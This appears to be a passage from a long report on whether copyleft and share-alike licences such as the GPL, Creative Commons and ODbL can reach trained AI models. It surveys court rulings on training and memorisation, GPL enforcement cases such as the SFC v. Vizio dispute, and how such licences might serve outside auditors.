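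The ruling could help writers of short factual works. Headnotes usually run to 800 characters or fewer and closely follow the wording of the opinions they summarise, yet the court found them original enough for copyright. Many Wikipedia paragraphs would pass the same test. Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) argues that this part of the decision misapplied the merger doctrine, which denies protection to wording when there are very few ways to express an idea.

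### Creative Commons' position on training

Under Creative Commons' 2025 guidance on AI training, share-alike applies when a developer needs copyright permission to use the licensed material and publicly shares that material or an adaptation of it. A developer that publicly shared a model that counted as an adaptation would therefore have to license the model on the same terms, while a developer that kept its model private would not. Creative Commons does not claim that every model trained on a share-alike work is an adaptation.

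Creative Commons has supported copyright exceptions under which its share-alike condition does not apply. In 2023 it published an article arguing that training generative AI on copyrighted works should be fair use. In June 2025 it proposed a separate tool, CC signals, with which the steward of a collection could state what it expects from AI developers in return for using the collection. With one of the proposed signals, the steward would ask that the resulting AI system be open, for example by meeting the Open Source AI Definition. This is close to a share-alike rule for models, but it relies largely on social norms, so a company that ignores it may face only criticism.

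### Whether the model contains the work

A model's weights do not store the training texts as files. Szkalej and Senftleben therefore conclude that in most cases the share-alike condition does not carry over to the finished model. They make an exception for memorisation, where a model retains a passage well enough to reproduce it. EU case law protects short extracts if they show the author's creative choices. Eleven words may be enough, and for sound recordings the threshold can be as low as two seconds. Writing in June 2024, before any of the rulings in the table, Szkalej and Senftleben thought memorisation too uncertain a basis for routine enforcement.

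The Munich court has since given it more weight. GEMA, which collects royalties for German songwriters, showed that ChatGPT would reproduce much of the lyrics of nine well-known songs in response to simple prompts. The judges concluded that the lyrics were fixed in the model's weights, even though they were stored only as probabilities. They ruled that the mining exception can cover copying for analysis but does not cover a lasting copy of a song in the finished model.

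The same court went further in its case against Suno, a music-generation company. The Freelance's *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright* (2026) reports that the court compared the model to an MP3 or JPEG file, which discards some of the original but still counts as a copy. It found that Suno infringed copyright by training in the United States, by memorising songs in the model, by offering the model to the public and through the model's output. The judges applied American fair use law to the training and ruled against Suno. They ordered the company to stop making the songs available and to disclose its revenues so that they could set damages.

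The High Court in London reached the opposite result in Getty. British law prohibits importing or distributing an infringing copy, and Justice Joanna Smith accepted that a downloadable model could in principle be one. But she found on the evidence that Stable Diffusion's weights had never stored the training images, so the model was not a copy of them. The conflict with Munich is partly factual, because GEMA could extract lyrics nearly word for word, while everyone in Getty treated the model as containing no stored pictures. The courts also disagree on the law, since the Munich judges inferred storage from the output and Smith looked for a copy in the weights themselves.

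American judges have not settled whether a trained model can itself be a copy or derived work of its training material. Early in the Kadrey case, in November 2023, Chhabria dismissed the claim that Meta's models were derived works of the authors' books, calling it "nonsensical". In August 2024 another California judge, William Orrick, let artists take a similar theory against Stability AI to the evidence stage. The US Copyright Office took a middle view in a draft report in May 2025, saying that weights could infringe where a model has memorised protected expression. In Bartz, Alsup assumed for the sake of argument that the models retained compressed copies of the books and still found the training fair, so an American author could prove memorisation and still lose.

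### The lawsuit over open-source code

Doe v. GitHub is the closest case to a dispute over copyleft. GitHub and OpenAI trained the coding assistant Copilot on public GitHub repositories, and in 2022 several programmers with code in those repositories sued both companies and Microsoft. They said that Copilot sometimes reproduced their code without the copyright notices and licence terms. They relied mainly on a law against removing copyright information from works and did not ask the courts to decide whether training infringed copyright, which let them avoid an argument about fair use.

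That strategy failed on appeal in *Doe v. GitHub, Inc*. Miller (2026), writing for the court, accepted that the programmers faced a substantial risk of injury and had standing to sue, but reasoned that Copilot removes nothing because it creates new works that never carried the notices. The programmers also argued that the companies had stripped the notices while preparing the training data, but the court refused to consider this argument because the programmers had not raised it in time. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group that had filed a brief in the case, welcomed the outcome. In *Victory! Appeals Court Rejects Expansive New Copyright Claim*, Joe Mullin describes the lawsuit as an attempt to stretch a narrow provision into a new source of liability.

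The court was interpreting a statute about notices, so its ruling does not decide whether Copilot's output can be a derived work. Copyleft authors could learn more from the case's two remaining claims, which are for breach of contract, one of them over the open-source licences. A court that enforced the licences as contracts might not need to decide whether the model was a derived work, but it would still have to find that the companies did something the licences regulate. wikiHow's suit against OpenAI raises related questions about a Creative Commons share-alike licence.

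### One model under three legal systems

Suppose a company in California trains a language model on English Wikipedia, the source code of a GPL-licensed photo editor, and much other material. It then releases the weights publicly under its own restrictive terms.

In the United States, Bartz and Kadrey favour the company. If the training was fair use and the weights retain nothing recognisable, neither licence has any effect. Thomson Reuters v. Ross would matter more if the company had built a rival encyclopedia or a tool to replace the photo editor. If a court did reject fair use, the company could argue that both licences allowed it to make private copies, so only the release of the weights needs examining. The Wikipedia editors and the programmers would then have to show that the weights contain their work. The company would also argue that distributing any fragments is itself fair use.

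The authors would do best in Germany. If the company had trained the model in Munich, the mining exception would probably cover the training unless the authors had reserved their rights. Because it trained in California, a German court might apply fair use, as the Munich judges did with Suno. But Suno's position was weaker because it had bypassed YouTube's download restrictions, whereas Wikipedia invites people to download its text. The authors would then argue that the model had memorised their work. Popular code is a likely candidate for memorisation, as programmers found in 2021 when Copilot reproduced a square-root routine from the GPL-licensed game Quake III Arena. If the model could reproduce a distinctive routine from the photo editor, the Munich rulings suggest that publishing the weights in Germany would distribute a copy of that routine, which the GPL allows only on its own terms.

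It is much less clear that the whole model would then have to go under the GPL. The licence covers the whole of a work based on the program, but not independent works that are only stored on the same disk. The company would compare the routine to one file among many. The programmers could answer that the model is a single work because nobody can separate the routine from the rest of the weights. The same difficulty arises for Wikipedia, because the Creative Commons definition does not settle whether memorising one paragraph makes a model of billions of weights adapted material. Even if the authors won this point, the company could withdraw the model and train it again without their work.

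In Britain, the authors would probably lose under Getty unless they could prove that the weights stored their work. British law is stricter than EU law on training because its exception for text and data analysis covers only non-commercial research. A company that trained there would need permission. But the GPL and the Creative Commons licence already permit private copying, so the stricter rule would not help the authors.

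### Openness as the price of an exception

A legislature could avoid most of these difficulties by requiring permission to train on copyrighted works, then exempting any developer that publishes certain things, such as the weights, training code and a description of the data. A developer that kept its model closed would have to negotiate with the authors.

Under such a statute, nobody would need to prove that a model is a derived work or has memorised anything. The duty would apply whether or not authors had chosen a share-alike licence, so it would cover newspapers and personal blogs as well as Wikipedia. Because the statute would specify what developers must release, authors with incompatible licences could not impose conflicting duties on the same model.

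Most proposals for conditional exceptions have asked for something other than release of the model. Christophe Geiger and Vincenzo Iaia, two copyright scholars, argued in 2024 for allowing generative AI training in exchange for a statutory payment to authors. The British government came somewhat closer to openness in December 2024, when it proposed an exception for commercial text and data mining, with a right for authors to opt out. It also proposed that developers be more transparent about their training material, but not that they release their models. Musicians, writers and publishers strongly opposed the plan. Szkalej and Senftleben's tailor-made licence does require release of the model in return for training, but authors must reserve their rights and offer those terms themselves. EU law also contains a limited precedent for linking an exception to how the user behaves. Article 3 of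 the directive is open to research organisations that are non-profit, reinvest all their profits in research or have a public-interest mission.

Developers would have reason to accept a share-alike duty in exchange for a copyright exception only if they did not already have one. The EU would have to narrow Article 4, which now imposes no such duty, and the United States would have to override the fair use rulings that favour developers. Authors would also object, because novelists who want to refuse the use of their work, or to be paid for it, gain little from being able to download the model. International copyright treaties restrict exceptions that conflict with the normal exploitation of works, and publishers who now sell training licences would argue that this exception does. A company could avoid a national rule by training abroad, unless the legislature also regulated the sale of models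 trained elsewhere.

The most serious weakness for outside oversight is that a closed developer could pay for licences instead of accepting the share-alike terms. Those terms would attract universities, small companies and firms that already publish their weights. The largest developers, which have the most to lose from publishing, also have the most money to spend on avoiding it.

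## Enforcing the GPL: who sued and what source code came out

Even if a share-alike duty applies to a model, someone has to enforce it against the developer. The GPL has been enforced for more than twenty years, mostly against makers of routers, televisions and other devices that ran GPL programs and came without source code. Few of these disputes reached a judge. According to the law firm Proskauer, advocacy groups that enforce open-source licences often settle with the company first. The table therefore leans towards disputes that were hard to settle.

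| Dispute | Who brought the claim | Time taken | What came out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linksys router, 2003 | Free Software Foundation, without suing | Months | Enough source code to build working firmware |
| Welte v. Sitecom, 2004 | An author of the code | Weeks | An order to follow the GPL or stop distributing |
| Andersen v. Monsoon, 2007 | Two authors | About six weeks | Source code, under a settlement |
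| BusyBox suit against 14 companies, 2009 | An author and Software Freedom Conservancy | Under eight months for the one judgment | Damages and a ban on sales in that judgment; most others settled |
| Jacobsen v. Katzer, 2006 | An author | Nearly four years | Money; the licence did not require source code |
| Hellwig v. VMware, 2015 | An author | Four years | Nothing |
| AVM router suit, ended by January 2025 | A buyer | Not comparable, as AVM chose not to appeal | The means to repair and reinstall the software |
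| Software Freedom Conservancy v. Vizio, 2021 | A buyer | More than eight years since the purchase | Six source releases, all incomplete according to the buyer |

### Linksys and OpenWrt

The most productive release of source code happened without a lawsuit. In June 2003 the programmer Andrew Miklas reported on the Linux kernel's mailing list that the WRT54G, a popular home router from Linksys, ran Linux but came without the source code. The Free Software Foundation raised this with Linksys and its new owner, Cisco, and Linksys published code within months.

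The release did not include source code for the router's radio chip driver, which remained a precompiled file. But programmers could build working firmware (the software installed in a device) from the rest, and owners could install it on the router. In January 2004 volunteers used the code to start OpenWrt, a free operating system for routers that now supports more than a thousand models. According to Software Freedom Conservancy, owners use it for things the manufacturer never offered, such as blocking advertisements on every device in the house.

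Cisco had already released code once, but its compliance did not last. Linksys moved the standard WRT54G to a proprietary operating system in 2005, and in December 2008 the Free Software Foundation sued Cisco over other Linksys products that still lacked complete source code. Cisco settled in May 2009, nearly six years after the first complaint, by appointing someone to supervise its compliance and making a donation.

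### Authors in court: Welte and BusyBox

Harald Welte, a Berlin programmer, helped write Netfilter, the firewall code in Linux, and later led the project. In 2004 he founded gpl-violations.org to pursue companies that shipped such code without complying with the GPL. Because he held copyright in part of Netfilter, he could sue for infringement on his own.

The first test came in April 2004, when the Munich Regional Court ordered the German subsidiary of Sitecom, a network-equipment maker, to stop distributing a router unless it complied with the GPL. The court confirmed the order in May. In 2006 a Frankfurt court rejected the argument that the GPL was invalid and ordered D-Link, another manufacturer, to pay the costs Welte had incurred in uncovering its violation. In 2007 the Munich court found that Skype had not complied with the GPL when it sold an internet telephone with only a leaflet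 giving a web address for the source code.

German courts can issue a preliminary order within weeks, which gives a company with a large stock of unsold routers a strong reason to settle. Welte's project had closed about a hundred cases by mid-2006, mostly out of court. But a preliminary order only prohibits distribution that violates the license, so the company can withdraw the product without releasing any source code.

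*Harald Welte wins European SFS Award* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the president of the Free Software Foundation Europe credited Welte's enforcement with making OpenWrt possible. The dates don't quite fit, since Linksys had published its code the year before Welte's gpl-violations.org existed. Welte's cases more plausibly helped by pressing other manufacturers to publish code for routers that OpenWrt could later support.

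Authors can also use their right to sue to make money. Patrick McHardy, who had led the Netfilter project, pursued companies over the GPL on his own, and critics accused him of doing it for money. The project suspended him in 2016, but nobody else could easily stop him because he owned the copyright in his contributions.

The first American GPL lawsuit, according to FOSS Force (2025), concerned BusyBox, a small program that bundles the basic commands a Linux device needs. Two of its developers, Erik Andersen and Rob Landley, sued Monsoon Multimedia in September 2007. Monsoon settled by publishing the source code, appointing a compliance officer, telling earlier customers about their rights and paying an undisclosed sum. Similar suits followed against other companies, including one against Verizon over routers it supplied to customers.

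In December 2009 Andersen and Software Freedom Conservancy sued fourteen vendors, including Best Buy, Samsung and JVC. Most settled. Westinghouse Digital Electronics, which sold televisions, was going out of business and stopped defending itself. In July 2010 the court awarded $90,000 in damages and about $48,000 in legal costs, banned further distribution and ordered the company to hand over its remaining televisions that contained BusyBox. Although this was on paper the most complete victory of the series, it produced no source code.

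Landley later turned against the campaign. In 2012 he wrote that he knew of no line of code that had entered BusyBox because of the lawsuits. This is a harsh measure of their success, since the GPL exists for the people who receive a program and does not promise improvements to its authors. A television owner could have used a vendor's source release even if the BusyBox developers found nothing worth keeping in it. But Landley was one of the plaintiffs, and his complaint shows how little the settlements gave back to the people who had to bring the claims.

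### Conditions, promises and proof of authorship

The plaintiffs in these cases relied on the rule that a person who ignores a licence's conditions infringes copyright. An American appeal court considered that rule in Jacobsen v. Katzer. Robert Jacobsen managed a free program for controlling model trains. Matthew Katzer's company copied files from it into a commercial product and left out the authors' names, the copyright notices and the description of changes that the licence required.

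The trial court thought Katzer had at most broken a promise in the licence, rather than a condition of it. When someone breaks a condition, the author can sue for infringement and seek an order to stop. Breaking a promise leaves the permission in place, and the author can sue for breach of contract. The usual remedy is then compensation for financial loss, and an author who gives a program away has little of that to prove.

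In August 2008 the Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit held in Jacobsen v. Katzer that the licence's terms were conditions, partly because it allowed copying "provided that" the user did certain things. When the case went back, the trial judge denied Jacobsen a preliminary injunction for lack of evidence of actual harm. Katzer settled in 2010 for $100,000 and agreed not to use the code. The licence, an early version of the Artistic License, did not require him to publish his own program, so the case supports the legal theory behind copyleft but is not an example of source release.

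An author who sues must also prove which code is theirs. Christoph Hellwig, a Linux kernel developer, sued VMware in Hamburg in 2015 with Software Freedom Conservancy's support. He argued that VMware had combined Linux code, including his own, with the closed-source core of ESXi, a product for running many virtual computers on one machine. If he was right, the GPL might have required VMware to release that core's source code.

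The court never decided this. In 2016 it dismissed the claim because Hellwig had not shown precisely which parts of the kernel he had written, whether copyright protected them and where they appeared in VMware's product. He had pointed to the kernel's public record of changes, but the judges wanted him to identify the code line by line. His appeal failed in 2019. VMware said it would remove the disputed Linux component anyway.

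Thousands of people have written the Linux kernel, often by changing a few lines in a function that someone else began. Hellwig was a prominent contributor with a detailed public history of his work, and VMware acknowledged using the code he sued over. Few authors of share-alike material will have stronger evidence than he did.

### Software Freedom Conservancy v. Vizio

A buyer does not have to prove authorship. In March 2018 an employee of Software Freedom Conservancy bought a Vizio smart television and found no source code with it. Its operating system, SmartCast, contained Linux, BusyBox and other programs licensed under version 2 of the GPL or under the Lesser GPL, a variant for code libraries that other programs use. The Conservancy wrote to Vizio in August 2018, and Vizio promised complete source code by the end of the year.

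PPC Land's *The Vizio open source trial* recounts the exchange as described in the Conservancy's complaint. Vizio sent its first source code release in January 2019 and its second in May, and eventually sent six, each supposedly complete. The Conservancy replied with six detailed reports. According to the complaint, none of the releases would fully compile, so nobody could turn them into a working program. They lacked some of the scripts that control compilation and installation, and all source code for BusyBox and several other components.

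In December 2019, Vizio and the Conservancy discussed the problems on a call with Vizio's chip supplier, which had provided part of the software. The following month, Vizio's representative wrote that the supplier would hopefully have something more substantial within weeks. Vizio did not reply to six further messages from the Conservancy. In July 2021 the Conservancy bought three more TV models, found no source code with those either, and sued Vizio in California that October.

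According to DLA Piper (2026), copyright holders brought all earlier American lawsuits over this version of the GPL. The Conservancy instead sued over a contract. *SFC v Vizio Complaint* (Mitchell, 2021) describes its theory that the GPL is an ordinary exchange in which a company gets permission to copy the software and promises source code in return. Under this theory, buyers are third-party beneficiaries, meaning that the promise was meant to benefit them and they can enforce it without having signed anything.

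Vizio moved the case to a federal court and argued that only copyright law applied, which would have left the Conservancy without a claim. In May 2022 Judge Josephine Staton sent it back to the state court. She reasoned that copyright gives nobody a right to receive source code, so a demand for it is a different kind of claim. She also described the duty to supply source code as a promise that can be enforced only as a contract.

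If the source-code duty is only a promise, a programmer who sues for infringement over missing source code has a weaker case than Welte or Andersen assumed. Staton was deciding which court should hear the dispute, so her description of the duty as a promise does not bind later courts on the merits. The clause also permits distribution "provided that" the distributor supplies source code, the same words that helped Jacobsen. Still, her ruling may have made it easier for buyers to sue while weakening authors' infringement claims.

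In the state court, Vizio quoted the Free Software Foundation and the Conservancy's own president, Bradley Kühn, who had both said publicly that only copyright holders could enforce the GPL. In December 2023, Judge Sandy Leal refused to end the case. She found nothing in the licences that excluded buyers, and left it to a trial to decide whether buyers could enforce them.

The Conservancy also argued that Vizio had made a contract with it directly, because a menu on the television offered the source code on request and a Conservancy employee had asked for it through customer support. Vizio (2025) objected that the Conservancy was changing its theory after four years. Leal leaned towards the Conservancy in a tentative ruling on 4 December 2025, which Software Freedom Conservancy's *Judge Issues Tentative Ruling in Favor of SFC* (2025) announced on the morning of the hearing. But according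 to Baker Botts' *When Consumers Enforce Open Source*, she found in her final ruling in February 2026 that the parties still disputed who had made the request and when, and sent both arguments to trial.

Vizio won a narrower point on 23 December 2025. In *Software Freedom Conservancy, Inc. vs. Vizio, Inc* (2025), heard in Orange County Superior Court, Leal held that the company must provide source code that others can obtain and revise "for use in other applications", but need not ensure that people can reinstall modified software and still have a properly working television. She reasoned that the drafters could easily have included such a duty in the licence if they had wanted one.

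The Conservancy replied the next day, in *Judge in Vizio Case Rules on Issue Irrelevant to Rights Under Copyleft* (2025), that it had never asked for this. It accepted that Vizio's own television application might stop working after an owner changed the system, but still expected to receive the scripts that install the GPL programs.

Corbet (2026), in *GPLv2 and installation requirements*, doubts that the ruling is so harmless. Many devices run only software that carries the manufacturer's digital signature, and the source code alone does not let an owner get past this. Corbet points out that owners must be able to install changed software to get any of the benefits listed in the complaint, such as keeping old televisions running and removing tracking. Version 3 of the GPL requires installation information for many consumer products. The Linux kernel never adopted that version, and Corbet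 thinks much of the industry might have abandoned Linux if it had.

The trial has been delayed repeatedly. Leal took it off her calendar in January 2026 because an older case needed the time, according to Kühn (2026) in *Some Unfortunate Delays in our Struggle for Copyleft Justice*. By June the Conservancy was listing trial dates of 10 to 19 August, according to Washington (2026) in *A TV Open-Source Trial Could Shape Whether Car Owners Can Demand Dashboard*. On 13 November Rijo still described the lawsuit as ongoing. The Software Freedom Conservancy's case page also lists it as ongoing, with a trial in "late 2026", but that entry was last updated in February. American law on whether a buyer can enforce the GPL therefore remains unsettled.

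A German buyer has already had more success suing AVM, a home router manufacturer. Software Freedom Conservancy's *SFC-funded lawsuit gets software repair and reinstall for users of AVM routers* (2025) reports that the suit secured the means to repair and reinstall the software. AVM chose not to appeal.

If the Conservancy wins in California, the remedy could matter more than the precedent. Baker Botts expects the Conservancy to have difficulty proving financial harm, but notes that the court could order Vizio to hand over the code. The copyright cases mostly ended with a payment, a ban on distribution or a settlement. An outside auditor would want an order to deliver the missing material.

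### What people have done with released code

In its complaint against Vizio, the Conservancy argues that source code would help protect viewers' privacy because outside developers could remove software that tracks what people watch. It argues that Vizio is unlikely to remove the tracking itself because the data is valuable to the company. Vizio reported nearly $300 million in gross profit from advertising and data in 2022, compared with $15 million from selling devices. In 2017 it paid $2.2 million to settle allegations that it had recorded what people watched on more than 11 million televisions without their consent.

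Owners could probably use the GPL to avoid tracking only by installing a different system without the program that identifies what is on the screen, if the television allowed that. That program may well be Vizio's own, and the GPL covers it only if it is based on GPL code, so even a fully compliant source release might reveal little about what the program collected. The US Federal Trade Commission and New Jersey's attorney general brought the 2017 tracking case under consumer-protection law.

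There is better evidence from other devices. Researchers in the BISmark project put modified OpenWrt software on routers in people's homes to measure broadband performance. Engineers working on bufferbloat, the delay that builds up when network equipment queues too much data, tested their remedies on a version of OpenWrt called CeroWrt, and several are now part of Linux. Both groups used the routers to study networks rather than to audit Linksys.

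Samsung's phones provide an example closer to an audit. Samsung publishes the source code of its modified Linux kernels, as the GPL requires. In 2020 Jann Horn, of Google's security team Project Zero, described a flaw in the Galaxy A50's kernel that Samsung had introduced with code meant to make the phone safer. Horn could read Samsung's additions line by line and explain why they were dangerous, and Samsung fixed the flaw.

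But outsiders do not always need source code to find security flaws. In 2013 the security researcher Craig Heffner found a back door in several D-Link routers by reverse-engineering the compiled firmware. Anyone whose browser sent a particular identification string could change the settings without a password. Heffner needed the skill to analyse the firmware and a copy of it, which came with every router.

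### Lessons for models

The closest thing so far to a GPL case about a model is a dispute over Stockfish, a GPL chess engine that uses a small neural network to judge positions. The German company ChessBase sold Fat Fritz 2, which was largely Stockfish with a different network, and Stockfish's developers sued in Munich in 2021 for breach of the licence. In a November 2022 settlement, ChessBase agreed to stop distributing Stockfish for a year and to appoint a compliance officer. No court decided whether the GPL covered the network's weights, and even here the developers based their case on the conventional code around the network.

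For most training material, the author's position would be closer to Hellwig's, but weaker. A volunteer who wrote part of a Wikipedia article or a few functions in a library would have to separate that contribution from everyone else's and then show that the model contains it. VMware's product at least contained identifiable Linux files. The Free Software Foundation has reduced the problem of divided ownership for some GNU programs by asking contributors to assign it their copyright, so that it can sue for the whole work. Wikipedia and most projects on GitHub have no such arrangement.

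A buyer's right to enforce the GPL would remove the need to prove authorship, but it would help least against the most secretive developers. The Conservancy has a claim because it bought a television with the software inside. Someone who downloads an open-weight model is in a similar position and might demand missing training code. A chatbot subscriber receives no copy of the model, so the GPL's promise of source code would not cover them. A licence for models could avoid Vizio's argument about beneficiaries by stating explicitly who may enforce it, such as users of a hosted service or an independent auditor.

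Enforcement also needs funding. The same few names recur in this record, and the most persistent, the Conservancy, depends on donations. A summer appeal raised about $250,000, according to a banner on its website, part of it to hire one full-time litigation lawyer. The writers in Bartz v. Anthropic could attract lawyers with the prospect of sharing a very large payment. A plaintiff who wants weights and training code released has no such payment to offer. A defendant could also offer cash to end the case, and a poorly funded plaintiff would find it hard to refuse.

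Vizio's six releases are the clearest warning about formal compliance. The Conservancy could at least show that they were defective, because an engineer can test source code by trying to compile it. Training data has no equally easy test. If a developer published a dataset with a tenth of the material missing, an outsider would have to train a model on it to see the difference, which few could afford, and the results would vary somewhat anyway. Weights are easier to check, since a damaged or incomplete file will usually not run, but an outsider still could not be sure that the company used the same weights in its own service.

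In her ruling on reinstallation, Leal declined to read into the GPL a duty that its drafters could have written down. A licence that demanded only "the model" might therefore yield the weights without the tokenizer (the component that splits text into the units a model processes) or the settings needed to run it. Detailed lists like the one in inno3's note leave a court less to infer.

Delay would hurt an auditor more than it hurts a television owner. A television bought in 2018 may still be in use, and its source code would still help keep it working. AI companies replace their leading models within months. If Vizio's timetable applied to a model released today, outsiders would still be trying to get a complete copy in the mid-2030s.

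## Creative Commons share-alike in court and in practice

The GPL disputes were about source code that companies had withheld. Most Creative Commons disputes concern photographs, worksheets and articles that anyone can already see, so courts have rarely had to decide whether share-alike requires anyone to release material. In the rulings that come closest to that question, courts read the licences narrowly.

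### Collections and adaptations

Art Drauglis posted a photograph of a canal lock in Maryland on Flickr under the Attribution-ShareAlike 2.0 licence. Kappa Map Group put the picture on the cover of a street atlas, credited it on the back and sold the atlas under ordinary copyright. Drauglis sued, arguing among other things that the atlas was a derived work and that Kappa therefore had to put all of it under the share-alike licence.

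Judge Amy Berman Jackson, of the federal trial court in Washington, DC, ruled for Kappa in August 2015. Version 2.0 of the licence distinguishes a derivative work, which recasts or transforms the original, from a collective work, which includes the original, whole and unmodified, alongside other independent works. Share-alike applies to derivative works but not to the other contents of a collective work. Jackson found that the atlas was a collective work because Kappa had not based its maps on the photograph. People could still copy the picture under Drauglis's terms, but the licence gave them no right to copy the maps.

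A training dataset usually resembles the atlas. Someone who publishes ten million web pages, some of them from Wikipedia, does not have to apply Wikipedia's share-alike terms to the other pages. Converting the articles into a format suitable for training doesn't change this, because under version 4.0 of the licence, purely technical changes of format, unlike translations, never produce adapted material.

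European Union law can extend the duty further, because it gives anyone who invests substantially in assembling a database the right to stop others from extracting large parts of it. The version 4.0 share-alike licences from Creative Commons cover that right as well as copyright. If a company puts a substantial part of a licensed database into its own database, and that database is protected by the same right, the company's database becomes adapted material, although the individual entries do not. A publisher in Paris that merged a large share-alike recipe collection into its own would therefore have a wider duty than Kappa did. However, the EU's text-and-data-mining exceptions also apply to the database right.

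A trained model does not fit either category well. Nobody can remove an article from a model's weights as easily as Kappa could have replaced the photograph, but that alone does not make the model an adaptation. Even if the model had memorised a paragraph, the developer could cite Drauglis and argue that the paragraph is like the photograph and the rest of the weights are like the maps. The ruling applies more clearly to products that contain a whole model. An app that bundles an unmodified share-alike speech recogniser with its own closed software looks much like the atlas. An auditor could examine the recogniser but would have no right to the rest of the app.

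### Contractors and cloud providers

Great Minds, an American non-profit, publishes a school mathematics curriculum called Eureka Math under a Creative Commons licence that combines share-alike with a ban on commercial use. School districts paid FedEx Office to photocopy it. Great Minds sued FedEx, arguing that although the schools' use was non-commercial, FedEx was copying for profit and owed royalties.

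The federal appeals court in New York rejected this argument in March 2018. Schools could have had their own staff make the copies, and nothing in the licence prevented them from hiring someone else. Great Minds brought a similar case against Office Depot in California and lost again on appeal in December 2019. That court held that a copy shop does not become a licensee bound by the terms if it only makes copies for a licensee's permitted use.

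Both cases concerned the ban on commercial use, but the same reasoning applies to share-alike. Suppose a hospital rents servers from a cloud company and pays it to fine-tune a model on share-alike medical articles. The cloud company is in FedEx's position, so any duty to share the result falls on the hospital. The hospital has that duty only if it provides the model to the public, and sending files to a contractor does not count as doing so. Version 3 of the GPL likewise expressly allows people to pass a program to contractors who run or modify it exclusively on their behalf.

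A provider loses this protection when it starts working for itself. If the cloud company kept the hospital's model and sold access to other customers, it would need its own permission. A chatbot developer that trains on scraped articles also could not plausibly claim to be its users' copy shop, because it chose the articles and built the model before any user asked for anything.

The Great Minds rulings make large cloud companies poor targets for enforcement. A few of these companies host models for a great many customers, so a duty on the hosts would have been convenient for authors and auditors. Instead, an author would have to pursue the customers one at a time. The rulings do help auditors slightly, since a university could pay a commercial laboratory to test a model under a non-commercial licence.

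### Suits over credit and payment

Photographers bring many of the Creative Commons cases that reach court, usually over missing credit. Concert photographer Larry Philpot let anyone use his picture of the musician Ted Nugent for free if they credited Philpot. The website Independent Journal Review used it without credit. In February 2024 a federal appeals court in Virginia rejected the site's fair use defence.

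A missing credit is easy to spot and prove, whereas share-alike applies only when the reuser has adapted the work, and most people who reuse a photograph simply copy it. Adaptations are usually on public display already, so the photographer gains little from a court order to license them openly. American law also allows damages of up to $150,000 for each wilfully infringed work, if the owner registered the copyright in time. Photographers therefore have more reason to sue for money than for open licensing.

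Some copyright owners have made a business of demanding payment for minor licence breaches. Creative Commons licences before version 4.0 end automatically on any breach and give the user no time to fix it. An owner can publish pictures under one of these older licences, search the web for reusers who made a small mistake in the credit, and threaten to sue unless they pay. Critics call such owners copyleft trolls, although many of the licences involved require only credit and have no share-alike condition.

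Creative Commons responded with enforcement principles. Under these, the main aim of enforcement should be to get people to comply with the license. Copyright owners should go to court sparingly, and they may seek compensation but should not make a business model of it. The principles are not binding. Flickr went further in 2022 and told members that it could remove the accounts of those who refused good-faith reusers a chance to correct their mistakes.

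A share-alike licence for models that allowed damages for every small breach would invite the same business, so its drafters would need to give licensees time to correct breaches.

Share-alike has done more for openness when volunteers used it to leave a company. In 2005, Internet Brands bought the domain name and servers of Wikitravel, a travel guide that volunteers wrote under a share-alike licence. The volunteers grew unhappy with the site's maintenance and the company's focus on making money from it, according to the complaint described in Law360's *Wikimedia Foundation Sues To Protect Travel Wiki Project*. They planned a new guide, Wikivoyage, with the support of the Wikimedia Foundation, the non-profit that runs Wikipedia. Internet Brands sued two of the volunteers in 2012, but the dispute ended in a settlement, and the English edition of Wikivoyage opened in January 2013 with text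 copied from Wikitravel.

Every article was already on the public website, so the volunteers could copy the text and carry on the project without a court ordering the text's release. People who wanted to leave a closed AI developer in the same way would first have to obtain the weights.

Publishers of share-alike material increasingly ask AI companies for money. iFixit, which publishes repair manuals under a non-commercial share-alike licence, tells readers that training AI on its data violates its terms of use, and offers to sell permission to companies that want to train language models. Wikimedia sells high-volume access to Wikipedia's content. Its customers include Google, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft, according to *Wikimedia Foundation strikes deals with Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, and Perplexity*. The foundation has also asked AI developers to give financial support and credit,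 and to use its paid service instead of crawling the site, but neither its requests nor iFixit's would open a model to inspection.

### The Open Database License

OpenStreetMap, a volunteer-made map of the world that anyone may use, has a licence that comes closer to reaching hidden training data. Until 2012 the project used a Creative Commons share-alike licence, which let a company correct the data, draw a map from the corrected version and share only the map. The company did not have to give contributors the corrected data.

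In September 2012 OpenStreetMap moved to the Open Database License (ODbL), written by the Open Knowledge Foundation's Open Data Commons project. The ODbL separates a database from a "produced work", such as a picture or text made from its contents. The maker of a produced work may license it as they please, but if they publish a work made from an altered version of the database, they must also offer the altered database.

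| What a company makes from OpenStreetMap | What it owes |
|---|---|
| A public map drawn from the unaltered data | Credit, and a notice saying that the data is available under the ODbL |
| A public map drawn from data the company has corrected | The corrected database, or all the changes, or the method of making them together with any added data |
| A public database that keeps OpenStreetMap's roads apart from the company's own hotel listings | Share-alike terms on the road data only |
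| Corrected data used only inside the company | Nothing |

Suppose a navigation company corrects OpenStreetMap's data and trains a model on it to predict journey times. If a court treated the published model as a produced work, the company would have to offer the corrected data. It might have to do so even if it kept the model on its own servers, because the predictions it shows to customers could also be produced works. Neither the ordinary GPL nor the Creative Commons licences require the publisher of a product to offer the data used to make it.

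This would help an auditor much less with a general-purpose model. A developer that trained on OpenStreetMap along with books and web pages would argue that its training set is a collection of independent databases, like the roads and the hotel listings. On that reading, it would have to share at most its altered copy of the map data. A licence that covered the whole training set would have to extend to material the licensor never supplied, which is the objection inno3 raised to the contextual copyleft proposal.

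The ODbL's legal basis is also uneven. Copyright protects the creative selection or arrangement of data but not facts such as the position of a road, and the United States has no equivalent of the European database right. The ODbL therefore also operates as a contract, which a company can dispute if it never agreed to the terms. Like the Creative Commons licences, it leaves copyright exceptions intact.

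Most complaints from OpenStreetMap contributors have been about credit. In 2012 they noticed that Apple's iPhoto app used OpenStreetMap data without credit, which Apple later added. The OpenStreetMap Foundation adopted detailed attribution guidelines in 2021, after years of similar complaints.

There is also some evidence that the share-alike duty works. Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and TomTom founded the Overture Maps Foundation in 2022 to publish shared map data. Its datasets of buildings and roads combine OpenStreetMap with other sources, and Overture releases them under the ODbL. It releases its dataset of shops and other places, which draws on different sources, under a permissive licence. These large companies accepted the duty for data they wanted to publish anyway, but not for data that did not require it. Overture is weak evidence of how companies behave when they keep a corrected database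 private behind a public map, because outsiders can see the map but cannot tell whether anyone has altered the data.

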